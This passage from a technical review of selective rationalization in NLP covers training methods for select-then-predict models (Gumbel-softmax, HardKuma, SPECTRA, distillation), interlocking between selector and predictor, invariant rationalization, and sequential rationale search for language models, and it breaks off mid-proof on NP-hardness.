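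The gap matters most when one mask is very bad. If the second mask gives the label a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the log of the average falls only to −0.80, but the average of the logs falls to −3.51. The marginal likelihood can stay high despite a useless mask if other masks predict the label well. The expected loss is low only if every mask the selector is likely to draw is sufficient by itself. The expected loss therefore suits an explanation better, because a reader sees one mask, not the average over all of them.

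The same thing happens with the squared error that Lei and colleagues use for beer ratings. If the true rating is 0.7 and two equally likely masks lead to predictions of 0.5 and 0.9, the average prediction is right, but the expected squared error is 0.04 because each prediction is off by 0.2, or a full star.

### The best selector always picks the same mask

Vafa and colleagues prove that, for a fixed predictor, a selector doesn't need randomness to be optimal. Each subset S has a score, log p(y | S) − λ|S|, which is high when a few words predict the label well. A selector's expected score is an average of these scores, so it can't exceed the highest one. A selector that always picks the highest-scoring subset achieves that maximum. If several subsets tie for the highest score, choosing randomly among them is equally good.

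Their theorem is about a selector that gets both the label and the text, whereas Lei and colleagues' selector gets only the text. The proof still works if we first average each subset's score over the labels that can occur with that text, but the best subset may change. For example, suppose we use the classifier from the "not bad beer" table with a penalty of 0.10 per word, and 90% of the reviews with these words are positive. A selector given the label does best by picking "not bad" for the positive reviews and "bad" for the negative ones. Without the label, it must use one mask for both, and its best choice is "not bad", with an average loss, including the penalty, of 0.56, compared with 0.62 for no words and 0.64 for the whole review.

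The result depends on using the expected loss. With a penalty of 0.18 per word and the label "positive", always picking "not bad" minimizes the expected loss plus penalty. If training instead maximized the log of the marginal likelihood minus the same average penalty, the best selector would pick "not bad" 58% of the time and no words otherwise. The empty rationales would reduce the average penalty, and the better draws would compensate for their lower likelihood.

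So a selector's probabilities are not degrees of belief about the true reason for a prediction. A mask that scores even slightly higher than all the others should get a probability of 1. Intermediate values mean that training hasn't converged, that several masks are tied, or that the network can't represent the best choice for every text. The degree of belief in a mask would be its posterior probability, which takes the label into account. In the example with two equally likely masks, Bayes' rule gives the first a posterior probability of 0.9, while the selector gives it 0.5.

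The theorem also shows that, for one text and one label, the best selector chooses the subset with the highest score, which also solves the penalty form of the search for a smallest rationale. A trained selector learns to guess this subset in one pass. Vafa and colleagues instead search for a rationale each time, adding one word at a time, with their hard constraint in place of the penalty.

They don't train a selector because doing so would take too much computation. A transformer computes one internal representation of each word and reuses it in every later prediction. Suppose the rationale for the tenth word includes the fifth, and the rationale for the fifth includes the third. The third word then influences the tenth through the representation of the fifth, even though it isn't in the tenth word's rationale. Preventing this would require separate representations for each prediction,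 and the computation would grow with the cube of the text's length instead of its square. At GPT-2's maximum length of 1,024 tokens, that is roughly a thousand times more work.

Their rationales are therefore latent variables only through this equivalence. Unlike Lei and colleagues' model, GPT-2 does not draw a mask as a step in computing its prediction. A rationale for GPT-2 approximates what an ideal selector would choose if someone trained one.

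### Smoothing the mask

If the best selector is deterministic, the random draws serve only to train it, and later researchers have looked for less noisy methods. The score-function gradient needs many draws because it uses only the total loss for each mask. With a smooth mask, backpropagation could compute how each word contributed to that loss.

The most common method is the Gumbel-softmax. For a word with probability p of being kept, it adds random noise to the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The noise is distributed so that the total is positive with probability p, so keeping the word whenever the total is positive would be an ordinary random draw. The Gumbel-softmax instead divides the total by a temperature τ and converts the result into a mask value between 0 and 1. For p = 0.8, the log-odds are 1.39. If the noise is −1.00, the total is 0.39, and the mask value is 0.52 at a temperature of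 5, 0.60 at 1 and 0.98 at 0.1. The gradient can pass through to the selector's weights because the noise doesn't depend on them and the mask value changes smoothly with p.

The drawback is that words can be partly selected. If a word's mask value is 0.52, the predictor receives its numerical representation at about half strength, and may learn to use words that the final rationale will leave out. The straight-through version avoids this by rounding the mask to zeros and ones before the predictor gets it, then ignoring the rounding when calculating gradients. The predictor then trains on real selections, but the selector's gradient estimate is biased, unlike the score-function estimate.

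Bastings and colleagues wanted word values that could be exactly 0 while still allowing a correct gradient. They draw each word's value from a Kumaraswamy distribution, a flexible distribution between 0 and 1 whose two parameters, a and b, come from the selector. They stretch the range to between −0.1 and 1.1, then set everything below 0 to 0 and everything above 1 to 1. When a and b are both 0.5, the resulting "HardKuma" variable is exactly 0 in 16% of draws, exactly 1 in 21%, and in between in the other 63%.

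Each draw starts from a uniform random number u, which plays the part of the noise:

k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a), and z = min(1, max(0, −0.1 + 1.2k))

With both parameters at 0.5, u = 0.1 gives a mask value of 0, u = 0.3 gives 0.21, and u = 0.9 gives 1. The predictor can't use a word with a value of 0. At test time each word gets the most likely of the three outcomes, and if that is "in between", it gets a fractional value. Bastings and colleagues rightly count every word with a value above 0 as selected, since even a word with a small value can influence the prediction.

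On the beer reviews, this model's precision was 98.1% for look and 96.8% for smell, 3.3 and 1.7 points higher than the rebuilt version of Lei and colleagues' model. On sentences from film reviews, it scored 45.8% when it kept about 40% of the words, 3.6 points above the model trained with the score-function gradient and 1.6 points below the full-text model. It also dropped relatively more of the words that annotators marked as neutral.

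### Setting the length

Lei and colleagues set a penalty for each word the selector keeps and find out only after training how much text it keeps. Researchers usually want to control the rationale's length, and they can target it directly in several ways.

Bastings and colleagues adjust the penalty for selecting words automatically during training. The HardKuma distribution has a simple formula for the probability that a word's value is 0, so they can calculate the expected number of selected words without drawing any masks. They choose a target share, and training raises the penalty while the expected share is above the target and lowers it while the share is below. This method, called Lagrangian relaxation, worked for their model, but when they tried it on the version with ordinary zero-or-one draws, training became unstable and the model sometimes selected every word.

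Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, replace the price with a starting belief. Their selector picks whole sentences, and they assume in advance that each sentence has a probability π of being needed, such as 0.2. If θⱼ is the probability that the selector keeps sentence j, the loss for a text is

E[−log p(y | x, z)] + β Σ [θⱼ ln(θⱼ / π) + (1 − θⱼ) ln((1 − θⱼ) / (1 − π))]

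The sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the selector's probabilities are from π. This penalty comes from the information bottleneck, a principle for finding a summary that holds as much information as possible about the label and as little as possible about the rest of the input. With π = 0.2 and β = 1, the penalty for a sentence is 0 if the selector keeps it with probability 0.2, 1.61 if the selector always keeps it, and 0.22 if the selector never does.

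Because this term penalizes certainty, the single-mask theorem no longer applies. Take a text that always has the same label, and suppose the label's probability is 0.9 with a certain sentence and 0.5 without it. If β is 1 and only that sentence is in question, the best selector keeps it with probability 0.31, which is what Bayes' rule gives for a starting belief of 0.2. These probabilities behave like beliefs, but about a model whose starting belief the researchers picked. At test time, Paranjape and colleagues use them only to rank the sentences, and keep the top share set by π, such as 20%.

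The divergence alone doesn't guarantee a short rationale. If a selector keeps everything, its mask carries no information about the text, but it still passes on the whole text. Setting π to a small value prevents this. In practice, this controlled the length accurately. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the selector kept 22% of the sentences against a target of 20%. When a penalty applied only above the same target was used instead, the selector kept 4%.

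Accuracy improved by less. On film reviews, the bottleneck model scored 84.0, the one with the penalty 81.8, and a full-text model 91.0. On FEVER, where the task is to check a claim against a document, they scored 84.7, 83.3 and 89.5 respectively. Adding human rationales for a quarter of the training examples raised the FEVER score to 88.8 but the film score only to 85.4. Both selectors used BERT, a pretrained transformer, and the Gumbel-softmax, because Paranjape and colleagues found the score-function gradient unstable.

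A faithful rationale can help the reader see what went wrong, even when it is a poor reason for the model's answer. For example, the model classified a negative review of *Babe: Pig in the City* as positive, and its rationale included sentences praising the first *Babe* film.

Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, drop random draws altogether. Their selector gives each word a score sᵢ and each pair of neighboring words a bonus r for being selected together. A solver then finds the mask that maximizes

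Σ sᵢzᵢ + Σ r zᵢzᵢ₊₁ − ½ Σ zᵢ²

where each value lies between 0 and 1 and their sum stays within a budget. The squared term makes the solution change gradually with the scores, so backpropagation works without sampling. Leaving out the bonuses, suppose "not", "bad" and "beer" have scores of 0.6, 0.9 and −0.2, and the budget is one word. The solver lowers the first two scores by 0.25 each so that they add up to 1, which gives the mask 0.35, 0.65, 0. If the score of "not" rises to 0.7, the mask becomes 0.40, 0.60, 0. The example also shows a weakness of the budget, which limits the sum of the mask values and not the number of words. Here two words share a budget of one.

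### How much the training method matters

Guerreiro and Martins also trained the main alternatives on the same data, each from five random starting points. The table gives the average and, in brackets, the worst and best runs. Agreement is the F1 score against human annotations. For the score-function and Gumbel-softmax models, which tended to select everything or nothing, they kept only the highest-scoring span of adjacent words of a set length.

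| Training method | Agreement, beer | Agreement, hotels | Classification F1, hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score function | 0.35 (0.18–0.42) | 0.14 (0.12–0.15) | 0.62 (0.34–0.72) |
| Score function with baseline | 0.41 (0.37–0.42) | 0.15 (0.14–0.15) | 0.55 (0.34–0.69) |
| Gumbel-softmax | 0.42 (0.41–0.42) | 0.36 (0.29–0.48) | 0.74 (0.65–0.84) |
| HardKuma | 0.37 (0.00–0.90) | 0.52 (0.37–0.57) | 0.90 (0.88–0.92) |
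| SPECTRA | 0.61 (0.56–0.68) | 0.37 (0.34–0.40) | 0.91 (0.90–0.92) |

On the beer reviews, HardKuma's best run agreed with the annotators far better than any run of SPECTRA, but its worst run did not agree with them at all, because with some starting points the model selected no words. SPECTRA's advantage is that it works in every run. On the hotel reviews, HardKuma agreed with the annotators better on average, and the two models classified about equally well.

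The score-function model does badly here, although the same kind of gradient gave Lei and colleagues a precision of around 95% on beer reviews. Precision and F1 aren't directly comparable, and the experimental settings differ. Even so, one well-tuned run is weak evidence of what the next run will select. This is awkward for an explanation, because two runs can predict equally well but select different words, and each selection can be faithful to its own predictor.

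### Learning from a larger selector

*Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) uses distillation to help train the selector: a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The method, REKD, first trains the teacher, a large select-then-predict model, in the ordinary way. The student then learns to predict the labels from its own rationales (weight 0.3) and to match the teacher's probabilities for keeping each word and for each label (weight 0.7). The masks come from the straight-through Gumbel-softmax, with a temperature that falls from 5 to 0.1 during training, so the student first learns roughly which words matter and later learns to make definite choices.

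On film reviews from IMDB, with rationales of about 10% of the words, the average accuracy over ten runs was as follows.

| Model | Whole text | Rationale, no teacher | Rationale, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base (teacher) | 91.4% | 91.2% | |
| BERT Small | 88.9% | 88.1% | 90.6% |
| BERT Mini | 87.7% | 86.3% | 89.2% |

Both students did better with a tenth of the words than with the whole text. But the whole-text versions were trained without a teacher, so this doesn't show that leaving words out improves accuracy. The small gap between the first two columns shows that, with a modern pretrained model, a tenth of a film review is nearly enough to tell whether the reviewer liked the film.

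REKD helps more when the selection problem is harder. It also works on images, where a rationale is a subset of 196 square patches. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, a small vision transformer scored 98.1% with the whole image, 88.9% with rationales of 15% of the patches, and 96.8% when a teacher was added. Imitating only the teacher's selections gave 96.7%, while imitating only its predictions gave 70.2%, worse than having no teacher. So the difficulty lies mostly in finding the right patches, since the network can predict well from a few patches when they are well chosen.

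*Learn from A Rationalist* argues that a rationale should reflect patterns in the training data even when they are bad ones, and it doesn't test whether people agree with the rationales. If a hospital's name predicts a cancer diagnosis in biased data, the name is a correct rationale, and a reader who sees it has reason not to trust the prediction. This is a fair argument against treating human agreement as the goal, but it leaves accuracy as the only measure. Accuracy doesn't show whether a student found the pattern itself or copied a selection that its teacher made for other reasons.

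### Training the classifier on the whole text

In all the select-then-predict models above, the predictor receives only fragments of the text, and most of these models lose some accuracy. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, instead use a single transformer that reads the whole text and outputs both a prediction and, for every class, a mask with values between 0 and 1. The classification part trains on whole texts like any other classifier.

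Training the masks requires two altered copies of the text for each correct class. One copy fades out the words with low mask values by blending them with a neutral filler, and the other does the same to the words with high values. Both copies go back through the same transformer. The loss is low if the transformer still predicts the correct class from the first copy but not from the second. The gradient changes only how the transformer produces masks from the original text, so the masks adapt to the classifier and the transformer doesn't learn to classify altered copies.

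The masks favor longer phrases because part of each word's score spreads to its neighbors. At the amount of spread that training encourages, an adjacent word gets 72% of the score, a word two positions away gets 26%, and a word three positions away gets 5%. As with the penalty for breaks in Lei and colleagues' model, some words are in the rationale because they are near other selected words.

On film reviews, the model's classification F1 was 97.5%, compared with 96.5% for an ordinary classifier and 93.0% for a two-network model like Lei and colleagues'. On 954 scientific abstracts about invasive species, the scores were 77.7%, 77.6% and 75.3%. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute the small gains over the ordinary classifier to variation between runs, and the main result is that producing rationales did not make classification worse. Removing the highest-scoring words from film reviews lowered the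 correct label's probability by 0.85 on average, compared with 0.21 for the two-network model. Part of that difference is expected because only the new model is trained with a loss that penalizes leaving evidence out.

However, the single transformer's prediction no longer has to come from the rationale, because every word of the text can still affect it. On the abstracts, keeping only the highest-scoring words lowered the correct label's probability by 0.09 on average, while for the two-network model it raised the probability by 0.05. The single transformer's mask is a second output, trained to agree with the prediction. This makes the mask closer to a post-hoc rationale produced without a search than to the latent variable in Lei and colleagues' model.

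## Why joint training can settle on the wrong words

Guerreiro and Martins found that the same select-then-predict model can pick different words from one training run to the next. Noisy gradients are one cause, but the problem can occur even with exact gradients because the selector and the predictor learn from each other. If one makes a poor choice early in training, the other can adapt to it and make it persist.

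### A game with two stable outcomes

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* calls the problem interlocking and explains it with a text of two sentences. Both help to predict the label, but one helps more. The selector picks a sentence, and the predictor specializes in a sentence. They share a payoff, the negative of the prediction loss, so higher is better:

| | Predictor specializes in the better sentence | Predictor specializes in the worse sentence |
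|---|---|---|
| Selector picks the better sentence | −1 | −10 |
| Selector picks the worse sentence | −20 | −2 |

Suppose both networks have settled on the worse sentence, with a payoff of −2. If only the selector switches, the payoff drops to −10, because the predictor hasn't learned to use the better sentence. If only the predictor switches, it drops to −20. They would have to switch together to reach −1, but each training step adjusts one network to suit the other's current behavior. The better sentence is also a stable choice, since the payoff would fall from −1 to −20 if only the selector switched away from it, and to −10 if only the predictor did.

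The outcome of training depends on the starting point. If the selector picks the better sentence with probability p, a predictor that specializes in that sentence has an expected loss of p + 20(1 − p), or 20 − 19p. One that specializes in the worse sentence has an expected loss of 10p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 8p. Specializing in the better sentence gives the lower loss only when p is above 2/3. A selector that initially picks each sentence equally often (p = 0.5) therefore trains the predictor to specialize in the worse one.

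### Why the loss is concave

One might hope to avoid this by letting the predictor adapt fully after every change to the selector. In the example, that doesn't help:

| p | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, specialized in the better sentence | 20 | 15.25 | 10.5 | 7.33 | 5.75 | 1 |
| Loss, specialized in the worse sentence | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7.33 | 8 | 10 |
| Loss of the best predictor | **2** | **4** | **6** | **7.33** | **5.75** | **1** |

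The loss in the last row rises from 2 to 7.33 before it falls to 1. A selector that starts with p below 2/3 can reduce the loss only by moving toward p = 0, where it always picks the worse sentence.

The paper proves that the loss always has this general shape. Let L(π, θ) be the expected loss when the selector uses the probabilities π and the predictor has the weights θ, and let L\*(π) be the lowest value of L(π, θ) over all θ. For fixed θ, the expected loss is an average weighted by the probabilities in π, so its graph is a straight line. L\*(π) follows whichever of these lines is lowest at each point, and such a curve can bend downward but never upward. In other words, it is concave:

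L\*(βπ₁ + (1 − β)π₂) ≥ βL\*(π₁) + (1 − β)L\*(π₂)

for any two selectors π₁ and π₂ and any β between 0 and 1. In the example, the loss halfway between the two pure choices is 6, while the average of their losses is 1.5. Mixing is expensive because one predictor has to handle both sentences. A concave function has its low points at the corners, where the selector always makes the same choice, and a bad corner can be lower than everything around it.

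The theorem allows bad corners but doesn't guarantee them, because a straight line is also concave. If one predictor could handle both sentences perfectly well, the loss would fall steadily from 2 to 1 as the selector moved toward the better sentence, so training could take it there. Even then, if the selector never picks the better sentence, the predictor isn't trained on it, so the first attempts to switch would still produce a high loss.

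### A2R's second predictor

Soft attention avoids this problem because it weights all the sentences instead of picking one, which averages the input rather than the loss. The paper proves that under some conditions the loss is convex, so it has no bad local minima. For a fixed predictor, the loss must curve upward strongly enough as the attention weights change, and a predictor trained with one set of weights must not perform too badly with another.

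The drawback is that the weights can be misleading. The loss is usually lowest when both sentences get some weight, and the worse sentence can get more. In the extreme case, a predictor with unlimited capacity could recover a sentence from a weight of 0.01 as well as from 0.99, so you couldn't tell from the weights which sentence mattered.

A2R, the paper's own method, combines the two. The selector produces one set of attention weights. A soft predictor uses them to weight the whole text, and a hard predictor receives only the highest-weighted part. The selector and the soft predictor minimize the soft predictor's loss plus λ times the disagreement between the two predictors' output probabilities. The hard predictor minimizes its own loss plus the same disagreement term. Only the hard predictor is used after training, so the unselected words still can't directly affect its predictions.

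To test A2R, the researchers deliberately caused interlocking in models trained on beer reviews. In one experiment, they first trained the predictor on only the first sentence of each review for 10, 15 or 20 passes through the data. That sentence usually describes the beer's appearance and contains the annotated rationale for smell or palate in at most 0.5% of test reviews. In another experiment, they added a comma or a period to the start of each review, with the mark matching the label 70%, 75% or 80% of the time. The table gives F1 scores against human annotations for models that select one sentence.

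| Setup | Smell, Lei et al. | Smell, A2R | Palate, Lei et al. | Palate, A2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence, 10 passes | 61.5 | 69.2 | 5.5 | 45.5 |
| First sentence, 15 passes | 49.3 | 51.7 | 1.3 | 27.7 |
| First sentence, 20 passes | 11.0 | 46.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Punctuation, 70% | 63.4 | 69.0 | 47.3 | 50.1 |
| Punctuation, 75% | 52.3 | 60.5 | 0.6 | 47.9 |
| Punctuation, 80% | 3.4 | 53.2 | 0.6 | 43.5 |

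The punctuation results are more informative because they show that training can fail to reach the minimum of a correct objective. Even at 80%, the right sentence predicts the label better than the punctuation does, so a selector that minimized the loss would ignore the punctuation. At that level, Lei and colleagues' model still chose the first sentence in nearly every review.

After 20 passes on palate, A2R also failed, selecting the first sentence 97% of the time. The researchers then set λ to 0 so that the selector learned from soft attention alone. This should rule out interlocking, but A2R scored only 2.2. They suspect that the predictor's gradients had become too small to learn from, which a convex loss doesn't prevent.

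On ordinary beer reviews, again with one-sentence rationales, A2R raised F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 for smell and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate, but only from 72.8 to 72.9 for appearance. This fits the interlocking account, because Lei and colleagues' model chose the reviewer's overall verdict as the rationale in more than 20% of cases during the first seven passes on smell or palate. The researchers found no such pattern for appearance.

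### Other repairs, and what they assume

Other methods also give the selector or the predictor a source of information besides the current rationale. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a third network that predicts the label from the words the selector leaves out. The selector pays a penalty of

max(loss from the rationale − loss from the other words + h, 0)

where h is a margin. If the losses are 0.3 and 0.5 and h is 0.4, the penalty is 0.2. To remove it, the selector has to move useful words into the rationale until the rest predicts the label badly enough.

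With 20% of the words selected, the third network raised the share of annotated words that the rationale covered from 80.0% to 85.2%. The third network had a larger effect when the selector first predicted the label from the whole text, which makes it easier for the selector to encode the label in the mask. With 10% of the words selected, that selector raised accuracy from 82.1% to 87.1%, but its precision fell from 86.1% to 68.4%. Adding the third network raised precision to 85.7%, with an accuracy of 86.2%.

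The paper proves that a sufficient, comprehensive and compact rationale minimizes the selector's objective. The proof assumes that all the important evidence fits within the length limit, which is doubtful for a long film review full of praise. It also doesn't show that training reaches the minimum. In the A2R experiments on ordinary beer reviews, the third network made little difference for smell and palate, with F1 scores of 66.7 and 50.3, and did worse on appearance.

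*FR* changes the predictor, on the premise that it learns too fast and adapts to poor rationales before the selector improves. Lei and colleagues' model agreed best with annotators when its predictor learned at about a fifth of the selector's rate. *FR* avoids tuning the two learning rates by using the same encoder, the part of the network that turns words into numerical representations, for selecting and predicting. The encoder processes the full text when selecting and the rationale when predicting, so it can't adapt to the rationale alone.

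The accompanying theorem states that an optimally trained FR model gives the same output for every rationale containing only uninformative words, so those rationales can't separate positive from negative reviews. But an optimally trained model has already escaped interlocking, and the theorem doesn't explain how training escapes it. The experiments are better evidence. After 20 passes on first sentences, FR still scored 70.6 for smell, compared with 73.4 after normal training. The drop for palate was larger, from 67.0 to 52.9.

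*Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces DAR, which adds a second predictor that is trained on whole texts and then frozen. The selector has to find words from which both predictors give the right label. Since the frozen predictor never adapts to the selector, it can't learn to predict the label from a meaningless rationale. The researchers had noticed that the predictor in Lei and colleagues' model sometimes fails on whole texts. Given full hotel reviews, it recognized only 1% of the positive reviews about service and none of those about cleanliness, although it did well on the rationales.

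DAR assumes that a network trained only on whole texts can evaluate fragments reliably. It also inherits whatever that network learned, including faulty patterns. REKD, the 2026 distillation method, has a similar weakness because its teacher's selector and predictor were trained jointly and may have settled on the wrong words.

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduces CAR, a method that trains networks against each other to find separate evidence for each class. For the class "positive", one selector picks words from positive reviews, and a second is trained to pick similar-looking words from negative reviews. A third network is trained to tell the two selections apart. Suppose "excellent" appears in 40% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones, while commas appear in 95% of both. If the first selector picks commas,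 the second can match it, but the second can find "excellent" in only 10% of its reviews. The first selector therefore does better by picking "excellent".

The proof for CAR treats a text as an unordered collection of words that occur independently within each class, so it doesn't cover phrases such as "not bad", whose meaning depends on how the words combine. CAR also does poorly on smell, possibly because annotators often marked passages with mixed opinions, while CAR selects text for only one side.

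The table compares F1 scores on the beer reviews. Within each column, the share of words selected differs by at most 1.3 percentage points between models. The short rationales contain about 10–13% of the words and the longer ones about 12–19%, close to the length of the human annotations.

| Model | Appearance, short | Smell, short | Palate, short | Appearance, longer | Smell, longer | Palate, longer |
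|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei et al. | 56.2 | 57.3 | 47.5 | 72.3 | 58.1 | 65.5 |
| CAR | 59.9 | 40.1 | 50.9 | | | |
| A2R | | | | 72.5 | 63.2 | 57.4 |
| FR | 63.2 | 68.2 | 61.8 | 82.8 | 73.4 | 67.0 |
| DAR | 71.7 | 68.5 | 58.2 | 79.8 | 74.4 | 66.6 |

The size of FR and DAR's lead over the original model depends on who trained the baseline. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) retrained the original model and FR with rationales of 9–10% of the words. The original scored 63.7 for smell and 58.7 for palate, and FR scored 64.2 and 60.2. FR's lead was therefore 0.5 and 1.5 points, compared with 11 and 14 in the table. Much of the apparent progress at this length may come from comparisons with a poorly trained baseline.

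The case for a repair is stronger with large pretrained networks. In the DAR experiments on appearance, a BERT version of the original model predicted 92.1% of labels correctly, but its rationales had an F1 of only 20.5. DAR predicted 89.9% correctly, and its rationales had an F1 of 72.8. DAR selected 18.7% of the words and the original model 15.8%, a difference far too small to explain the gap in F1.

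### When the objective itself rewards the wrong words

Better training can't help if the wrong words predict the label as well as the right ones. Correlated beer ratings cause this problem, and Lei and colleagues avoided it by choosing which reviews to train on.

*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example in which three sentences predict a rating equally well. Suppose that each review has one sentence about smell, one about palate and one giving an overall verdict, and that each sentence is positive or negative. The smell sentence is positive half the time and matches the smell rating 90% of the time. The verdict also matches the smell rating 90% of the time, independently of whether the smell sentence does. The palate sentence agrees with the other two when they agree, and is random when they don't, so it matches the rating with probability 0.81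 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.9. Because the three sentences are equally informative about the rating, maximizing predictive accuracy doesn't favor the one about smell.

Chang and colleagues break the tie with data from several environments, such as different brands of beer. Suppose the smell sentence is positive 60% of the time for a second brand, and nothing else changes. The table shows the probability of a positive smell rating when a given sentence is positive.

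| Positive sentence | First brand | Second brand |
|---|---|---|
| Smell | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Overall verdict | 0.900 | 0.926 |
| Palate | 0.900 | 0.912 |

Only the smell sentence relates to the rating in the same way in both environments. The rule is therefore to find the most predictive rationale such that adding the environment doesn't improve the prediction. In training, one predictor receives only the rationale and another also receives the environment. The selector minimizes the first predictor's loss plus a penalty for any advantage the second has.

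Such differences can be hard to detect. Telling 0.912 from 0.900 with reasonable confidence would take roughly 5,000 reviews per brand that contain a positive palate sentence. The method needs environments that differ more than this, and a record of which environment each text came from. It also assumes that the right words have the same relationship to the label in every environment.

Chang and colleagues first tested the method on film reviews with added punctuation that matched the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other. In the test reviews, it matched only 10% or 30% of the time. Lei and colleagues' model selected the punctuation in 78% of test reviews and classified 72.3% of all test reviews correctly. The invariant model never selected the punctuation and classified 87.1% correctly. The third network from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* would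 make this problem worse, because it penalizes the selector for leaving out any predictive symbol.

They then trained on beer reviews with highly correlated ratings, grouped into two environments by the strength of the correlation. These are the F1 scores for 20-word rationales:

| Model | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei et al. | 12.3 | 34.3 | 21.6 |
| With third network | 14.5 | 35.8 | 22.6 |
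| Invariant | 53.5 | 42.6 | 48.0 |

Accuracy hardly reflects these differences. For appearance, the model with the third network was the most accurate on the validation reviews, at 82.6%, compared with 81.3% for the invariant model. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021) applied the invariant model's constraint to detecting toxic language.

Palate words are a faithful rationale if the model uses them to predict smell, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. The same is true of the hospital's name in biased cancer data. Invariant rationalization trains a different model that relies on smell words, so it can't improve the explanation of the original model.

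Wei Liu's group, which also developed FR and DAR, has looked for alternatives to predictive accuracy as the criterion for selecting words. Its 2023 and 2024 papers draw on causal ideas, including d-separation, a rule for determining which variables in a causal diagram are independent. A 2025 method replaces the prediction loss with the norm, or overall size, of the network's final-layer representation.

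### Correlations that the selector creates

The selector can create misleading correlations even in data that has none. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and the word "glass" appears in half of each, so it doesn't help predict the label. If the selector happens to pick "glass" in 80% of the positive reviews that contain it and 20% of the negative ones, then 80% of the rationales with "glass" come from positive reviews. The predictor learns that "glass" means positive, which rewards the selector for picking it in positive reviews even more often. Liu and colleagues show a real case in which the whole rationale for a positive appearance rating was a period.

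Their main demonstration is less convincing. They trained a predictor on a randomly selected 10% of each review's words, and it classified about 95% of the training reviews correctly. A predictor trained on whole reviews classified only about 58% correctly from the same fragments. They conclude that the first predictor had learned to use meaningless patterns. But a random selection that ignores the label can't create a real correlation with it. The first predictor also did much worse on new reviews, so it had probably memorized its training data. The second predictor may have made some of its errors because it had never trained on fragments.

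The repair adds a network, the attacker, that selects words from each review to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats "glass" as positive, the attacker can pick "glass" from negative reviews. The predictor then trains to give both labels a probability of 0.5 on the words the attacker selects.

The attacker might also pick a real complaint from a mostly positive review, and the predictor would then learn to discount real evidence. Liu and colleagues show that this effect is limited. If a positive phrase is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, the predictor still gives "positive" a probability of at least 0.75. In the worst case, the phrase comes equally often from the selector, with a target of 1, and from the attacker, with a target of 0.5, so the average target is 0.75.

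When rationales contained about 10% of the words, the attacker raised the original model's F1 from 48.8 to 57.8 for appearance, from 63.7 to 66.6 for smell and from 58.7 to 62.0 for palate. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so a gain of three points could easily be luck. But F1 rose in all 18 comparisons on beer reviews (three aspects, three rationale lengths, and both the original model and FR), which is unlikely to be chance.

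## Vafa and colleagues' search for the words behind each generated token

Vafa and colleagues don't train a selector. Instead, they search for each rationale with an existing language model, because a selector that works for classifying texts is hard to reuse for generating them. Their method also avoids interlocking, which can happen only when a selector and a predictor are trained together, but that had little to do with their choice.

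One obstacle is the number of masks. A classifier needs a single mask of 100 entries for a 100-word review. A language model that generates 100 tokens needs 100 masks, each covering all the tokens before the one being predicted, for a total of 4,950 entries. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes each generation step as a classification over the vocabulary, with an input that grows by one token each time. Each step needs its own mask because a word may matter for one prediction and not for another. "Tuesday" isn't needed to predict "constitutionality", but it would be needed if the article went on to say what the court did the next day.

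The other obstacle is that information leaks through shared representations. Even when "Supreme" is hidden, it can still influence a prediction through the stored numbers for "Court". A selector requires so much computation because it has to prevent this leak throughout training.

The search prevents the leak by giving the model only the selected words and computing everything from them. Skipping the selector also loses nothing in principle, because the best selector would always pick the same subset for a given text and token.

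### The objective for one token

Call the tokens so far y₁ to yₜ₋₁ and the token to be explained yₜ. If S is a set of earlier positions and y_S the tokens at those positions, the problem is

minimize |S| subject to argmax p(y′ | y_S) = yₜ

where the argmax is the token y′ with the highest probability. A solution always exists if yₜ was the model's top choice given the full context, because the full context then meets the constraint. It may not exist if the model drew yₜ at random from its probabilities, as chatbots often do. The example in Vafa, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *sequential rationales*, the code released with the paper, avoids this problem: GPT-2 continues "The Supreme Court on Tuesday" by always taking the most likely token, and the search then explains the text token by token.

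The constraint doesn't require the model to be confident. A token can rank first with a probability of 10%, even if it had 90% given the full context. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) sets a stricter condition in a related problem, finding the shortest run of tokens at the end of a context from which the model still predicts the actual next token. That token's probability must exceed the runner-up's by at least 0.2.

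Because those tokens have to be consecutive, a context of 1,000 tokens has only 1,000 candidates, few enough to try them all. The drawback is that the run includes everything in between. The rationale for "constitutionality" has four words, but the shortest run that contains all four is nine words long, out of ten in the context. Unlike a rationale, a run shows only how far back the model needs to look, not which of the words there it needs.

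### Why exact search is hard

Finding the smallest sufficient subset is NP-hard when gaps are allowed between the words. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, prove this for neural network classifiers in which a fixed filler value replaces each dropped input. They show that a fast method for finding this subset would also solve satisfiability, the classic hard problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true.

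Take a formula φ with n variables. First check the assignment in which every variable is true. If that works, φ is satisfiable and there is nothing left to do. If it doesn't, build a network that computes

φ or (x₁ and x₂ and … and xₙ)

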